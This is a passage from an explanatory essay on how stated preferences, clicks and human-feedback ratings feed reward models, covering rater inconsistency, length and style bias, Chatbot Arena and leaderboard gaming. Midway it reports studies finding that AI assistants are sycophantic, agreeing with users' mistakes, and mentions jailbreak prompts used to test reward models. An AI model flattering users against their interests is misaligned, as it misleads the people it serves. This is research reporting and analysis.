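Young adults in one study said they wanted higher-quality news than they engaged with. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. The participants then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them to show how much of each kind they would like in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but they had not engaged significantly more with the high-quality sources while scrolling.

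The study cannot show how common this gap is, because the researchers wanted to interview people who had one. They excluded the four who did not, and their final sample was 20 people. They also set a low threshold for a gap, counting anyone who engaged with low-quality news but gave that kind of content no more than one coin. An equal split would have given each post 1.25 coins, so giving one coin was hardly a rejection.

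In the interviews, participants built a news feed for a fictional person, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative, by choosing from 15 posts. Their feeds favoured trustworthy sources and had about as broad a political mix as a feed ranked by engagement. Kim and colleagues conclude that following stated preferences need not create an echo chamber.

That seems to contradict the Twitter audit, but the tasks were very different. Kim and colleagues deliberately included posts from across the political spectrum, and their participants were choosing for someone else. A liberal may think a young conservative should read CNN but not want to read Fox News themselves.

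Two participants wanted to build an educational and trustworthy feed but did not know which sources were reliable. They ended up choosing attention-grabbing posts much like those in an engagement-based ranking, so their choices did not reflect their stated preference for trustworthy news.

Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, compared stated interests with clicks over six months for 698 readers of a mobile news app. The category that a reader clicked on most was among their stated interests 77% of the time. When Park paired each reader's clicks with another reader's interests, the figure was still 62%, presumably because some categories are popular with almost everyone.

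Park also compared each reader's stated interests with their three most-clicked categories using *Jaccard overlap*, the number of categories that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose a reader picks politics, sport and science but mostly clicks on politics, crime and weather. One category out of five appears in both lists, so the overlap is 0.2. The average was 0.23, compared with 0.16 when Park matched each reader's clicks with another reader's stated interests.

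Some of the mismatch comes from how the score is calculated. A reader who selects ten interests but has clicked on only three categories cannot score above 0.3. Many readers had also clicked very little, and the average score rose to 0.30 among those with at least five clicks.

Readers may have described their interests accurately despite the remaining mismatch. About 65% of the clicks came from the app's headline sections and only 14% from its category pages. Someone interested in science may still click on a headline about a flood because it is that day's news. Clicks from category pages, where people choose a subject first, matched their stated interests better than clicks on headlines did. The data also record only whether someone opened an article, not whether they read it.

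### The case for trusting behaviour

People's answers can mislead in ways their behaviour does not. Someone who asks for long reports on foreign policy but never opens one may be describing who they would like to be. Asking about an "ideal" feed, as Kim and colleagues did, probably encourages such answers. People may also want to impress whoever is asking.

What people say they want can also be vague. Someone who asks for "more science" could mean photographs of galaxies or articles about drug trials, and a few weeks of clicks would show which. Behaviour can reveal tastes people did not know they had. Someone who has never heard of competitive sheep-shearing cannot ask for it, but may watch every video about it they are shown.

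Behaviour also involves giving something up. A person who spends an hour on a series gives up whatever else they could have done with the hour, but they give up nothing by saying that they like documentaries. This is a good argument for trusting a paid subscription or a long trip to a concert, but a poor one for trusting a tap on a screen, which takes almost no effort. In the two-selves model, people can also spend time without deciding that it is worth spending. The user in the fourth row of the table gives up eight items' worth of other activities for a visit that leaves them no better off.

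The quantity of behavioural data is an advantage, because engineers can learn about millions of items that nobody will ever rate in a survey. But the data may over-represent some kinds of behaviour. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that fast emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and more consistent from one person to the next. They are therefore easier to predict, so a system trained to predict behaviour will mostly learn about them. Lerman proposes this as a research framework and does not test it, but the angry political tweets in the Twitter audit are consistent with it.

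How much aspiration distorts people's answers remains uncertain. The Twitter, Facebook and news studies all compared what people said with what they did or were shown. None gave people the feed they had asked for and checked weeks later whether they were glad to have it.

### Which of the two is endorsement?

In *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) define *considered preferences*, a concept close to endorsement, as the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. They contrast these with revealed preferences, the choices people make among whatever options they happen to notice.

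A stated preference does not automatically meet these conditions. A participant rating an eighteenth tweet may answer as carelessly as someone scrolling through a feed, and may not know whether the tweet is accurate. Some actions meet the conditions better. Someone who deletes an app after thinking about it for a month has revealed a preference that they have also reflected on. Whether a choice or answer meets the conditions depends on how the person reached it, and neither a click nor a survey response records that. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about algorithms that predict clicks when their designers hope to learn what people prefer. They argue that algorithms should infer the state of mind behind an action as well as predict the action.

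People can want to see something, even after thinking about it, without believing it is true or good. They may also avoid accurate news about a war because it is distressing. In the Twitter audit, participants said whether they wanted to see tweets like the one in front of them. A reader who said yes to an angry tweet about the other party might still have called it unfair if the researchers had asked.

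Revealed and stated preferences can both be evidence of endorsement, but neither is the same as endorsement. An answer is good evidence when the question is about the judgement that matters and the person has had time to think. Actions are good evidence if they are deliberate and take enough effort or money that people would not do them idly. If someone says they want science news and regularly goes to the science page, their answer and their behaviour support each other.

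Engagement and stated preferences are both weak evidence when a person has no settled preference. One young adult interviewed by Kim and colleagues thought many users have no strong preference about their news. Another said someone might feel liberal on some days and different on others. Such a person could sincerely ask for liberal news on Monday and not want it by Thursday.

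## Pairwise choices by people without a settled preference

A reader with no strong preference about their news can scroll on, but a paid annotator has to answer. An annotator asked to pick the better of two answers on whether a city should tax sugary drinks will click on one even if they have no view on the matter, and the recorded click looks the same as one from an annotator who does.

Survey researchers found this problem long before AI developers did. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. Ghafouri and colleagues recount that the correlation between earlier and later answers was quite low on several issues, and that many people seemed to answer almost at random. People with no real opinion give these answers, called *non-attitudes*, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey results can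 change dramatically when "I don't know" becomes an option.

A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever the question makes salient. The classic evidence is the preference reversal, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated in 1971. Many people would rather play a bet with a high chance of a small prize than a bet with a low chance of a large one, yet put a higher price on the second bet. Choosing seems to draw attention to the chance of winning, and pricing to the size of the prize. Similarly, an AI developer could get one ranking of two answers by asking people to choose between them and the opposite ranking by asking people to score each one.

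Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference carries some information, because it shows what matters to a person when the question draws their attention to it.

### One answer, several scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two datasets of human feedback. In PRISM, people score AI answers by how much they like them. In PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful requests to an AI are, from 0 to 100. The researchers called two scores inconsistent if the same person gave similar items scores at least 15 points apart, which is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores.

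Their strictest test used only PRISM cases in which someone had scored the same model's identical answer to an identical prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44 such pairs of scores, with an average difference of 35 points, and sorted them into four kinds:

| Kind of response | What it reflects | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real opinion | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 by one person | 25 (57%) |
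| Constructed preference | Whichever consideration was salient at the time | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 (32%) |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or careless reading | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 | 4 (9%) |
| Genuine preference | A real view that is not fully settled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person, scored 63 and 85 | 1 (2%) |

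They recommend that developers exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, fix the task where it confuses people, and train on genuine preferences.

The percentages describe only pairs that were already inconsistent, so they do not show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole. The researchers also sorted the pairs using their own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. They classified all 18 inconsistent pairs about greetings, thanks and similar content as non-attitudes. They take this as support for their categories, but it largely follows from their method, because they used the type of content to assign the categories.

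PluriHarms tested whether wording changes people's judgements of harm. One researcher chose three pairs of requests that, in the researcher's view, asked for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's harm scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron control systems while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. In four other pairs, one request was meant to be clearly worse than the other, but people scored the milder request as more harmful by over 15 points in 7.9% of cases. These rates come from only seven pairs and could be quite different for other requests.

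### Two rates for the same dataset

Across all similar items in PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of scores (19.9%) were inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs. These figures could both be correct for the same data. If one rater had 90 pairs and was inconsistent on nine, while two others each had five pairs and were inconsistent on three, the overall rate would be 15% but the median rater's would be 60%.

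More likely, the two figures come from different sets of pairs. A check in the paper's appendix uses the same similarity cutoff but covers 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% are inconsistent. The median of 56.4% fits this larger set much better. In PluriHarms, where the main analysis and the check both use 673 pairs, the overall rate of 35.7% is close to the median of 36.7%.

Neither PRISM figure measures how often people contradict themselves about the same answer, because the researchers matched items mainly by prompt, and one prompt can receive different answers. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. A rater who gives 80 to a good answer and 40 to a poor one is rating correctly, and the larger set presumably contains many such pairs.

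### Removing inconsistent raters

Inconsistency would do little harm if it were spread evenly around the right verdict. To test this, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each PluriHarms rater an inconsistency ratio for each theme, such as self-harm or privacy:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of that rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores within a theme vary as much as scores picked at random. Raters with ratios below the median, who were more consistent, gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than those above it. Removing the less consistent raters therefore makes the verdicts stricter as well as less noisy. The researchers report that removing them flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

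The flips come from simulated panels of five raters, with a score of 50 as the threshold for harm. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels drawn only from the more consistent half gave a different verdict on 17 prompts, and those drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11. Some verdicts would probably change with any half of the raters, because a panel of five can easily split three to two.

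If strict raters' scores bunch together at the top of the scale, that alone would also make them look more consistent by this ratio. A rater who gives 100 to every request about self-harm looks perfectly consistent, while one who scores mild requests lower than dangerous ones looks less so.

Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering out inconsistent raters improves a reward model. They also studied scores rather than pairwise choices, and people may be more consistent when choosing between two answers than when picking a number from 0 to 100.

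### What repeat agreement can mean

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of how often people repeat a pairwise choice. In the main study, participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. A model wrote both answers, one with access to facts about the participant and one without. Participants could rate either answer as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

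The raters favoured the same answer again in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called it much better (73.9%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better (58.6%). With samples this small, the difference could be due to chance. Even if we treat every judgement as independent, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 60% to 84% for strong preferences and from about 41% to 75% for slight ones. The researchers still considered the slight preferences too unreliable for testing their reward model.

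Suppose that people repeat 75% of their choices between two answers. One possibility is that half the choices are fully settled and the other half are coin flips. Everyone repeats the settled choices, and a coin flip matches the previous one half the time:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

Another possibility is that nobody is settled or indifferent, and on each occasion everyone picks the answer they lean towards with probability p. They agree with themselves if they pick it twice or pick the other answer twice:

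p² + (1 − p)² = 0.75, so p ≈ 0.85

The same calculations for the memory study give:

| Choices repeated | Share of coin flips, if the rest are settled | Lean, if everyone leans equally |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50% | 85 to 15 |
| 73.9% (strong preferences) | 52% | 85 to 15 |
| 58.6% (slight preferences) | 83% | 71 to 29 |

These calculations assume that people must pick a side. In the memory study they could also declare a tie, which they did in about 18% of the judgements the researchers kept, so someone answering at random would pick the same side again only about 41% of the time. With that correction, the estimated share of random answers falls to about 44% for strong preferences and 70% for slight ones.

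The distinction matters because coin flips contain no information, while a lean of 85 to 15 is a real preference that becomes clear over many choices. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a lean can be defensible. Asking everyone a third time would not show which explanation is right, because all three answers would be identical in 62.5% of cases under either one. Asking a fourth time would help, because about 19% of cases should split two against two if half the choices are coin flips, compared with about 9% if everyone leans.

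The two explanations also set different limits on how well a reward model can predict people's choices. If half the choices are coin flips, even a perfect model will be right only 75% of the time. If everyone leans 85 to 15, it can be right 85% of the time. A model's accuracy can therefore exceed the rate at which people repeat their own choices, and also the rate at which raters agree with each other. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes 5,651 comparisons in which experts agreed with each other 71.4% of the time, and treats this as a practical upper limit for models trained on the data. If all the experts leaned towards the same answer in each comparison, and always equally strongly, the limit would be about 83%.

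People can be much more consistent when the question has a clearer answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a study in which people rated how similar two AI answers were. When they saw a pair again after a long delay and in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point on a five-point scale.

### Reasons written after the choice

People can give sincere explanations for choices they never made, so asking annotators to explain their choices may not reveal whether they had a settled preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI answers and then justify the choice on a separate page. In 200 trials, the page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants failed to report the swap in 91% of these trials, an effect psychologists call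 *choice blindness*.

One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The next page showed the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate.

Participants who accepted a swapped answer may still have had a preference when they first chose. The justification page did not show the other answer, so they had to rely on memory, and some may have noticed the swap without objecting. About 40% showed some form of awareness of it, and some justifications matched the answer the participant had originally chosen. Real annotation software does not swap answers, so choice blindness would not corrupt the recorded choice. But choice blindness does make a plausible explanation weak evidence that the annotator had a settled reason when choosing.

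The answers came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and Wu's participants also agreed with the choices recorded there only 56.1% of the time. Many of these pairs may be too close for most people to have a firm preference.

### Length, formatting and confidence

When neither answer is clearly better, small differences in presentation can decide the choice. In the memory study, the differences in length and number of headings between the two answers were the strongest predictors of clear preferences, stronger than whether the remembered facts were relevant to the question.

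People may reward length without thinking of it as a priority. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people said they valued in AI answers with what they rated highly. Length influenced the ratings more than any other feature, although the survey of priorities did not include it. In their own words, 32% of participants praised detail and 12% praised brevity. What participants asked for also correlated with how they rewarded length, so some of them seem to have had a real preference about it. A longer answer may also be better because it covers something the shorter one leaves out.

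The effect is not always large. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a consistent but modest preference for longer answers, and concludes that length alone cannot separate chosen answers from rejected ones. Preferences also differ between datasets. According to *Feedback Forensics* (2025), raters in two research datasets preferred polite answers, but voters on public chatbot leaderboards did not appear to.

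Consistency checks can expose raters who answer at random, but not those who consistently judge the wrong thing. For example, a rater who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice whenever a pair is repeated.

Confidence is harder to separate from quality than length is, since good answers often sound confident. A person who does not know the subject has little to judge by except how convincing an answer sounds. In a 2023 study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred a convincingly written answer that agreed with a user's mistake over a correct one.

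### Agreement with the user

Sharma and colleagues also found that five leading AI assistants showed *sycophancy*, meaning they flattered or agreed with users even when this was inaccurate or against the users' interests. In the human feedback they analysed, raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. This suggested a simple explanation, that raters like agreement and models learn to provide it.

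Newer evidence suggests the effect is weaker and depends on the dataset. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. They used an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to rate each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In 299 checked examples, the grader's verdicts matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time.

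The researchers then compared preferred and rejected answers in three datasets. HH-RLHF contains choices by crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena contains votes by members of the public, and Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
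| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

When one answer was more agreeable than the other, people chose it about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Part of this tendency is good judgement. When users made valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in the first two datasets.

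Agreement with invalid claims is better evidence of sycophancy. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people may take on different roles in each dataset. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own prompts and may pick what they like, while Community Alignment may encourage people to think about values.

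The comparison is observational, so agreeable answers may also have won because they were longer or friendlier. The results do not support the idea that people everywhere prefer flattery. If most users in a dataset are right, raters will reward agreement for good reasons, but a model trained on their choices may learn to agree even with users who are wrong.

### Votes on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, publicly ranks AI models by its visitors' votes. Visitors compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and they can declare a tie. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, which gives one score to each AI model instead of one to each answer.

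In 2024 the site introduced an adjustment for style, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. It adds terms to the formula:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. The z values are the differences between their answers in length, headings, bold text and lists, and each γ is the estimated effect of that difference on votes. For length, z starts from the difference divided by the total:

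(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Comparing an answer of 40 tokens (words or parts of words) with one of 20 gives 0.33, while comparing 520 with 500 gives only 0.02. This reflects how much more noticeable a 20-token difference is between short answers than between long ones.

Length mattered most. In LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a later version of the analysis, length had a coefficient of 0.238, compared with 0.029 for headings. Between otherwise equal models, a one-unit advantage in length on the adjusted scale raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. When the site first adjusted its rankings for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first place on hard prompts.

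Arena also studied tone and found that very enthusiastic answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. After Arena adjusted for tone and emojis as well as formatting, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking.

The adjustment cannot fully separate style from substance. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang note that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better, so adjusting for length may also remove some credit for quality. The right adjustment also depends on the task. According to its changelog, Arena stopped adjusting its search leaderboard for style in August 2025 while it studied how style affects votes there. The public leaderboard described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) also adjusts for how long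 answers take to load.

Some influences on votes have nothing to do with the answers. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons between two models in 2026. Users favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had already been talking to. Arena now corrects for both biases. It excludes votes in these chats if the user skips the comparison, and describes each remaining vote as a decisive preference, although a user may choose an answer without having a clear preference.

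### The "Leaderboard Illusion"

Companies have a strong incentive to do well on such a leaderboard. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million comparisons and found that a few companies tested many private versions of their models before choosing which to release. Meta tested 27 before it launched Llama 4.

Choosing the best of many scores makes a model look better than it is. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. In practice the versions also differ, so a company can pick the one whose style voters like best. In April 2025 the site said Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (Willison, 2025).

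Developers also benefit from access to the votes and prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. In one experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. Its win rate on a test made from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The gain may partly reflect better answers to the kinds of questions Arena users ask, but it does not show that the model improved on other kinds of questions. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

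LMArena rejected much of the criticism in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any company could submit as many private versions as the site had capacity for, and that identical models had received scores of 1069 and 1054, a difference within the margin of error. But a company can exploit random errors of this size by choosing the best of many scores.

As of October 2026, the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allow companies to test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for a fixed limit on private versions and publication of every score. However, Arena now requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model. If it tested the model privately before release, it marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. For early listings, companies must also confirm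 in writing that the tested model is the one they will release.

New votes should reduce the advantage of a version that scored well by luck, since that luck does not carry over to them. But they will not remove the advantage of a version chosen because voters like its style, since new voters will probably like that style too.

### Is it only inattention?

A sceptic could attribute most of this evidence to carelessness rather than to non-attitudes or constructed preferences. Annotators work quickly for little money, so the person who scored the reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 may have been careless with the slider. If so, clearer tasks and stricter attention checks should solve the problem.

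Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistencies remain even among people who pass attention checks and answer clear-cut items consistently. Demographic, psychological and behavioural traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers cannot simply screen out a recognisable group of bad annotators.

In PluriHarms, 5% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart to a pair of harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, and 24% did so for the pair about nuclear reactors. Two random numbers between 0 and 100 differ by more than 30 about half the time. If careless people scored both pairs at random, the 5% would imply that about a tenth of the raters were careless, and they would account for only about 5 of the 24 percentage points on the reactor pair.

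This argument rules out random clicking as the main cause, but not skimming. Someone who skims a technical request may notice "ignoring alarms" in one version and miss the equivalent phrase in the other. Skimming would distort answers to the Goldman Sachs questions less, because those are obviously harmless. Skimming also resembles preference construction, since both make the judgement depend on whatever stands out.

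Arena filters out voters whose choices look arbitrary, but a usually careful voter can still choose arbitrarily between two similar answers. More time would help a voter who skimmed the answers recognize a preference they already had, but a voter without a preference could read both carefully and still have nothing stable to report.

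## What a reward model learns when people choose for different reasons

To see what a gap between two Bradley-Terry scores means, it helps to write people's motives into the formula.

Suppose a website asks people which of two articles about a new bypass they would rather share. In a simple model, the log-odds of choosing article A (the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B) are a weighted sum:

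log-odds of A = w₁E + w₂I + w₃S + b

- E is how much more the person endorses A than B.
- I is how much more interesting they find A.
- S is how much more they expect A to please their audience.
- b is the effect of the interface, such as A's place at the top of the list.

The weights set how much each motive counts. A reward model fitted to the choices estimates only the total. Here are two groups of readers with the same total, with the weights already multiplied in:

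| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | +1.0 | −0.3 |
| Interest | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Social payoff | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| Interface | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Total | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Choose A | 60% | 60% |

The fitted scores put A ahead by 0.4 in both groups, although the second group endorses B.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves a general version of this result. Xing writes the log-odds as η + βΔ, where Δ is the difference in value that a person would see after weighing everything relevant, β is how much attention they give that difference, and η covers everything else, such as order, format and habit. Whatever values we assign to the answers, some η reproduces the observed choices exactly. Therefore, neither more data of the same kind nor a larger reward model can settle which values are right.

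Even if η is zero, β and Δ appear only as a product. A 50–50 vote can therefore mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much worse in a way few raters notice, such as a wrong dose in a fluent medical answer.

How much harm the other motives do depends on how they are spread across answers and people.

### Random answers

Suppose that 80% of attentive raters prefer answer A to answer B, and that 30% of all ratings are coin flips. A's share of the votes is

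0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71

The coin flips shrink the best-fitting gap between the scores by about a third, from ln(80/20), or 1.39, to ln(71/29), or 0.90. A still scores higher, and would with any share of coin flips below 100%.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, with enough data, the fitted scores rank answers by their average value if the errors in people's judgements are independent and follow the same reasonably regular distribution for every answer. Experiments also suggest that reward models tolerate a lot of random error. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that after added noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 AI-generated labels, results still improved with more data, along much the same curve as before.

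### A bias in one direction

Now suppose that 30% of raters always choose B because it flatters the user, and that 65% of the other raters, who are attentive, prefer A. A gets 0.7 × 0.65, or 45.5% of the votes, and B gets 54.5%. A reward model trained on all the votes scores B 0.18 higher than A, whereas one trained only on the attentive raters' votes would score A 0.62 higher than B.

More votes make this error more certain. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) explains that the share of votes for an option is an unbiased estimate of p, the share of the population who would choose it, with variance p(1 − p)/m for m independent votes. With 100 votes, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, and A would still lead by chance about one time in six. With 10,000 votes, the standard error is about half a point, and B is practically certain to win.

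If a share p of attentive raters prefer A and biased raters always choose B, the majority choice becomes B once biased raters make up more than 1 − 0.5/p of all raters. This threshold is 23% when 65% of attentive raters prefer A and 47% when 95% do, so bias reverses the result most easily on questions that closely divide attentive raters.

Real raters' inconsistencies can also skew the average in one direction. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, leaving out the less consistent raters shifted the average score, so their inconsistencies did not cancel out.

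### People with different stakes

A vote can mislead even when everyone answers carefully and sincerely. Suppose that 60% of people gain 1 unit of benefit from answer A compared with B, and 40% lose 5. A wins the vote by 60 to 40, but its average effect is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4

If the minority lost only 0.5 each, the average effect would be +0.4 and the votes would be exactly the same.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which saves the majority a little time but could leave poorer students unable to afford a degree.

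The researchers call a student's income *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects the feedback but is not in the reward model's input. They prove that when comparisons involve hidden context, no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from them, even with unlimited data.

The instructions that raters received can also be hidden context. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part separately and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on harmlessness alone scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7% of the prompts. The combined model did so for 25.1%, because harmful answers to such prompts often look helpful. But the harmlessness model was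 no better than chance at identifying the more helpful answer, so training on harmlessness alone does not solve the problem.

### The Borda count

A reward model produces one ranking even when people choose for different reasons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this ranking follows the *Borda count*. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for each rival a voter ranks below them.

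An answer can win every head-to-head vote and still not have the highest Borda count. In an example from Xing, answer A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. Raters easily see that B is better than C, but pay little attention to what makes A better than either. At one level of attention, the percentages are:

| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
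| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 88% | 64% |
| C | 40% | 12% | – | 26% |

The majority chooses correctly in every comparison, but a reward model trained on equal numbers of each comparison still ranks B first. So random error is harmless only if it affects all the comparisons equally.

The Borda count can also favour an answer that nobody likes much. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, imagine three equally large groups who want summaries of different lengths:

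| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the first group | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Value to the second group | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to the third group | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary ranks first, although it has the lowest average value. A choice shows which summary someone prefers but not how strongly, so the third group's mild preference carries too much weight.

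The result also depends on which options people compare. Shirali and colleagues estimated how much different political groups valued the options in 1,519 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. For 306 of the questions, they could change the Borda ranking by changing only how often each option appeared in the comparisons, and in 136 of those cases the winner changed too. Two companies could therefore survey the same people and train their chatbots to prefer different answers.

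The average benefit is still not always the right target. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving extreme preferences less weight hurts the students who need the grant, but also limits the influence of a small group with dangerous preferences.

Xing looked for signs of such distortions in 15,001 decisive votes between 32 AI models on Chatbot Arena. If one score per model explained all the votes, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons would add up to zero, apart from chance. The sums differed from zero by more than chance would explain (p = 0.008), but the difference was small and weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Uneven attention could have caused it, or the mixing of votes on different prompts by different people. A single score per model seems to summarise these votes fairly well, although it can still reflect a bias that most voters share.

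### Silence counted as disapproval

Reactions such as hearts raise a further problem, because most people who approve of an answer never react. Imagine a chatbot that answers 1,000 questions about break-ups and 1,000 about tax returns:

| | Break-ups | Tax returns |
|---|---|---|
| Users who approve of the answer | 600 | 900 |
| Share of those users who tap the heart | 10% | 2% |
| Hearts | 60 | 18 |

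If engineers record every answer without a heart as 0, the reward model learns to predict a 6% chance of a heart for the break-up answers and a 1.8% chance for the tax answers. It scores the break-up answers higher, although more people approved of the tax answers. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes both parts of the problem, that a satisfied user may do nothing and that some answers are more likely than others to draw a reaction.

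A chatbot cannot choose what people ask, and differences between topics cancel out if training compares only answers to the same prompt. But the same problem can arise between two answers to one question. If a warm goodbye makes satisfied users more likely to tap the heart, the reward model will score it highly even if the goodbye doesn't increase the number of satisfied users.

Counting only the people who react does not solve the problem, because satisfied and dissatisfied users respond at different rates. Let q be the share of answers that satisfy users, r₁ the chance that a satisfied user leaves a rating and r₂ the chance that a dissatisfied one does. If everyone rates honestly, then

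share of ratings that are positive = q r₁ / (q r₁ + (1 − q) r₂)

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system with 34% positive feedback but an estimated true quality of 83%. This gap would arise if dissatisfied users were about 9.5 times as likely to respond as satisfied users. Feedback would also be 34% positive if only 34% of answers were satisfactory and everyone were equally likely to respond, so the ratings fit both explanations.

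Morandi and Viswanathan simulated this problem with a dataset in which GPT-4's scores stood in for true quality. The raw average of the ratings was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical corrections that assumed little about response rates were wrong by 22 to 33 points, and a correction that started from rough expectations about those rates was wrong by 4 to 13. They suggest basing these expectations on how often thumbs-up arrive and how far thumbs-down outnumber them. Both figures also depend on quality, so an engineer still has to assume how much of the imbalance comes from people's willingness to respond.

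### Why optimisation makes a bias worse

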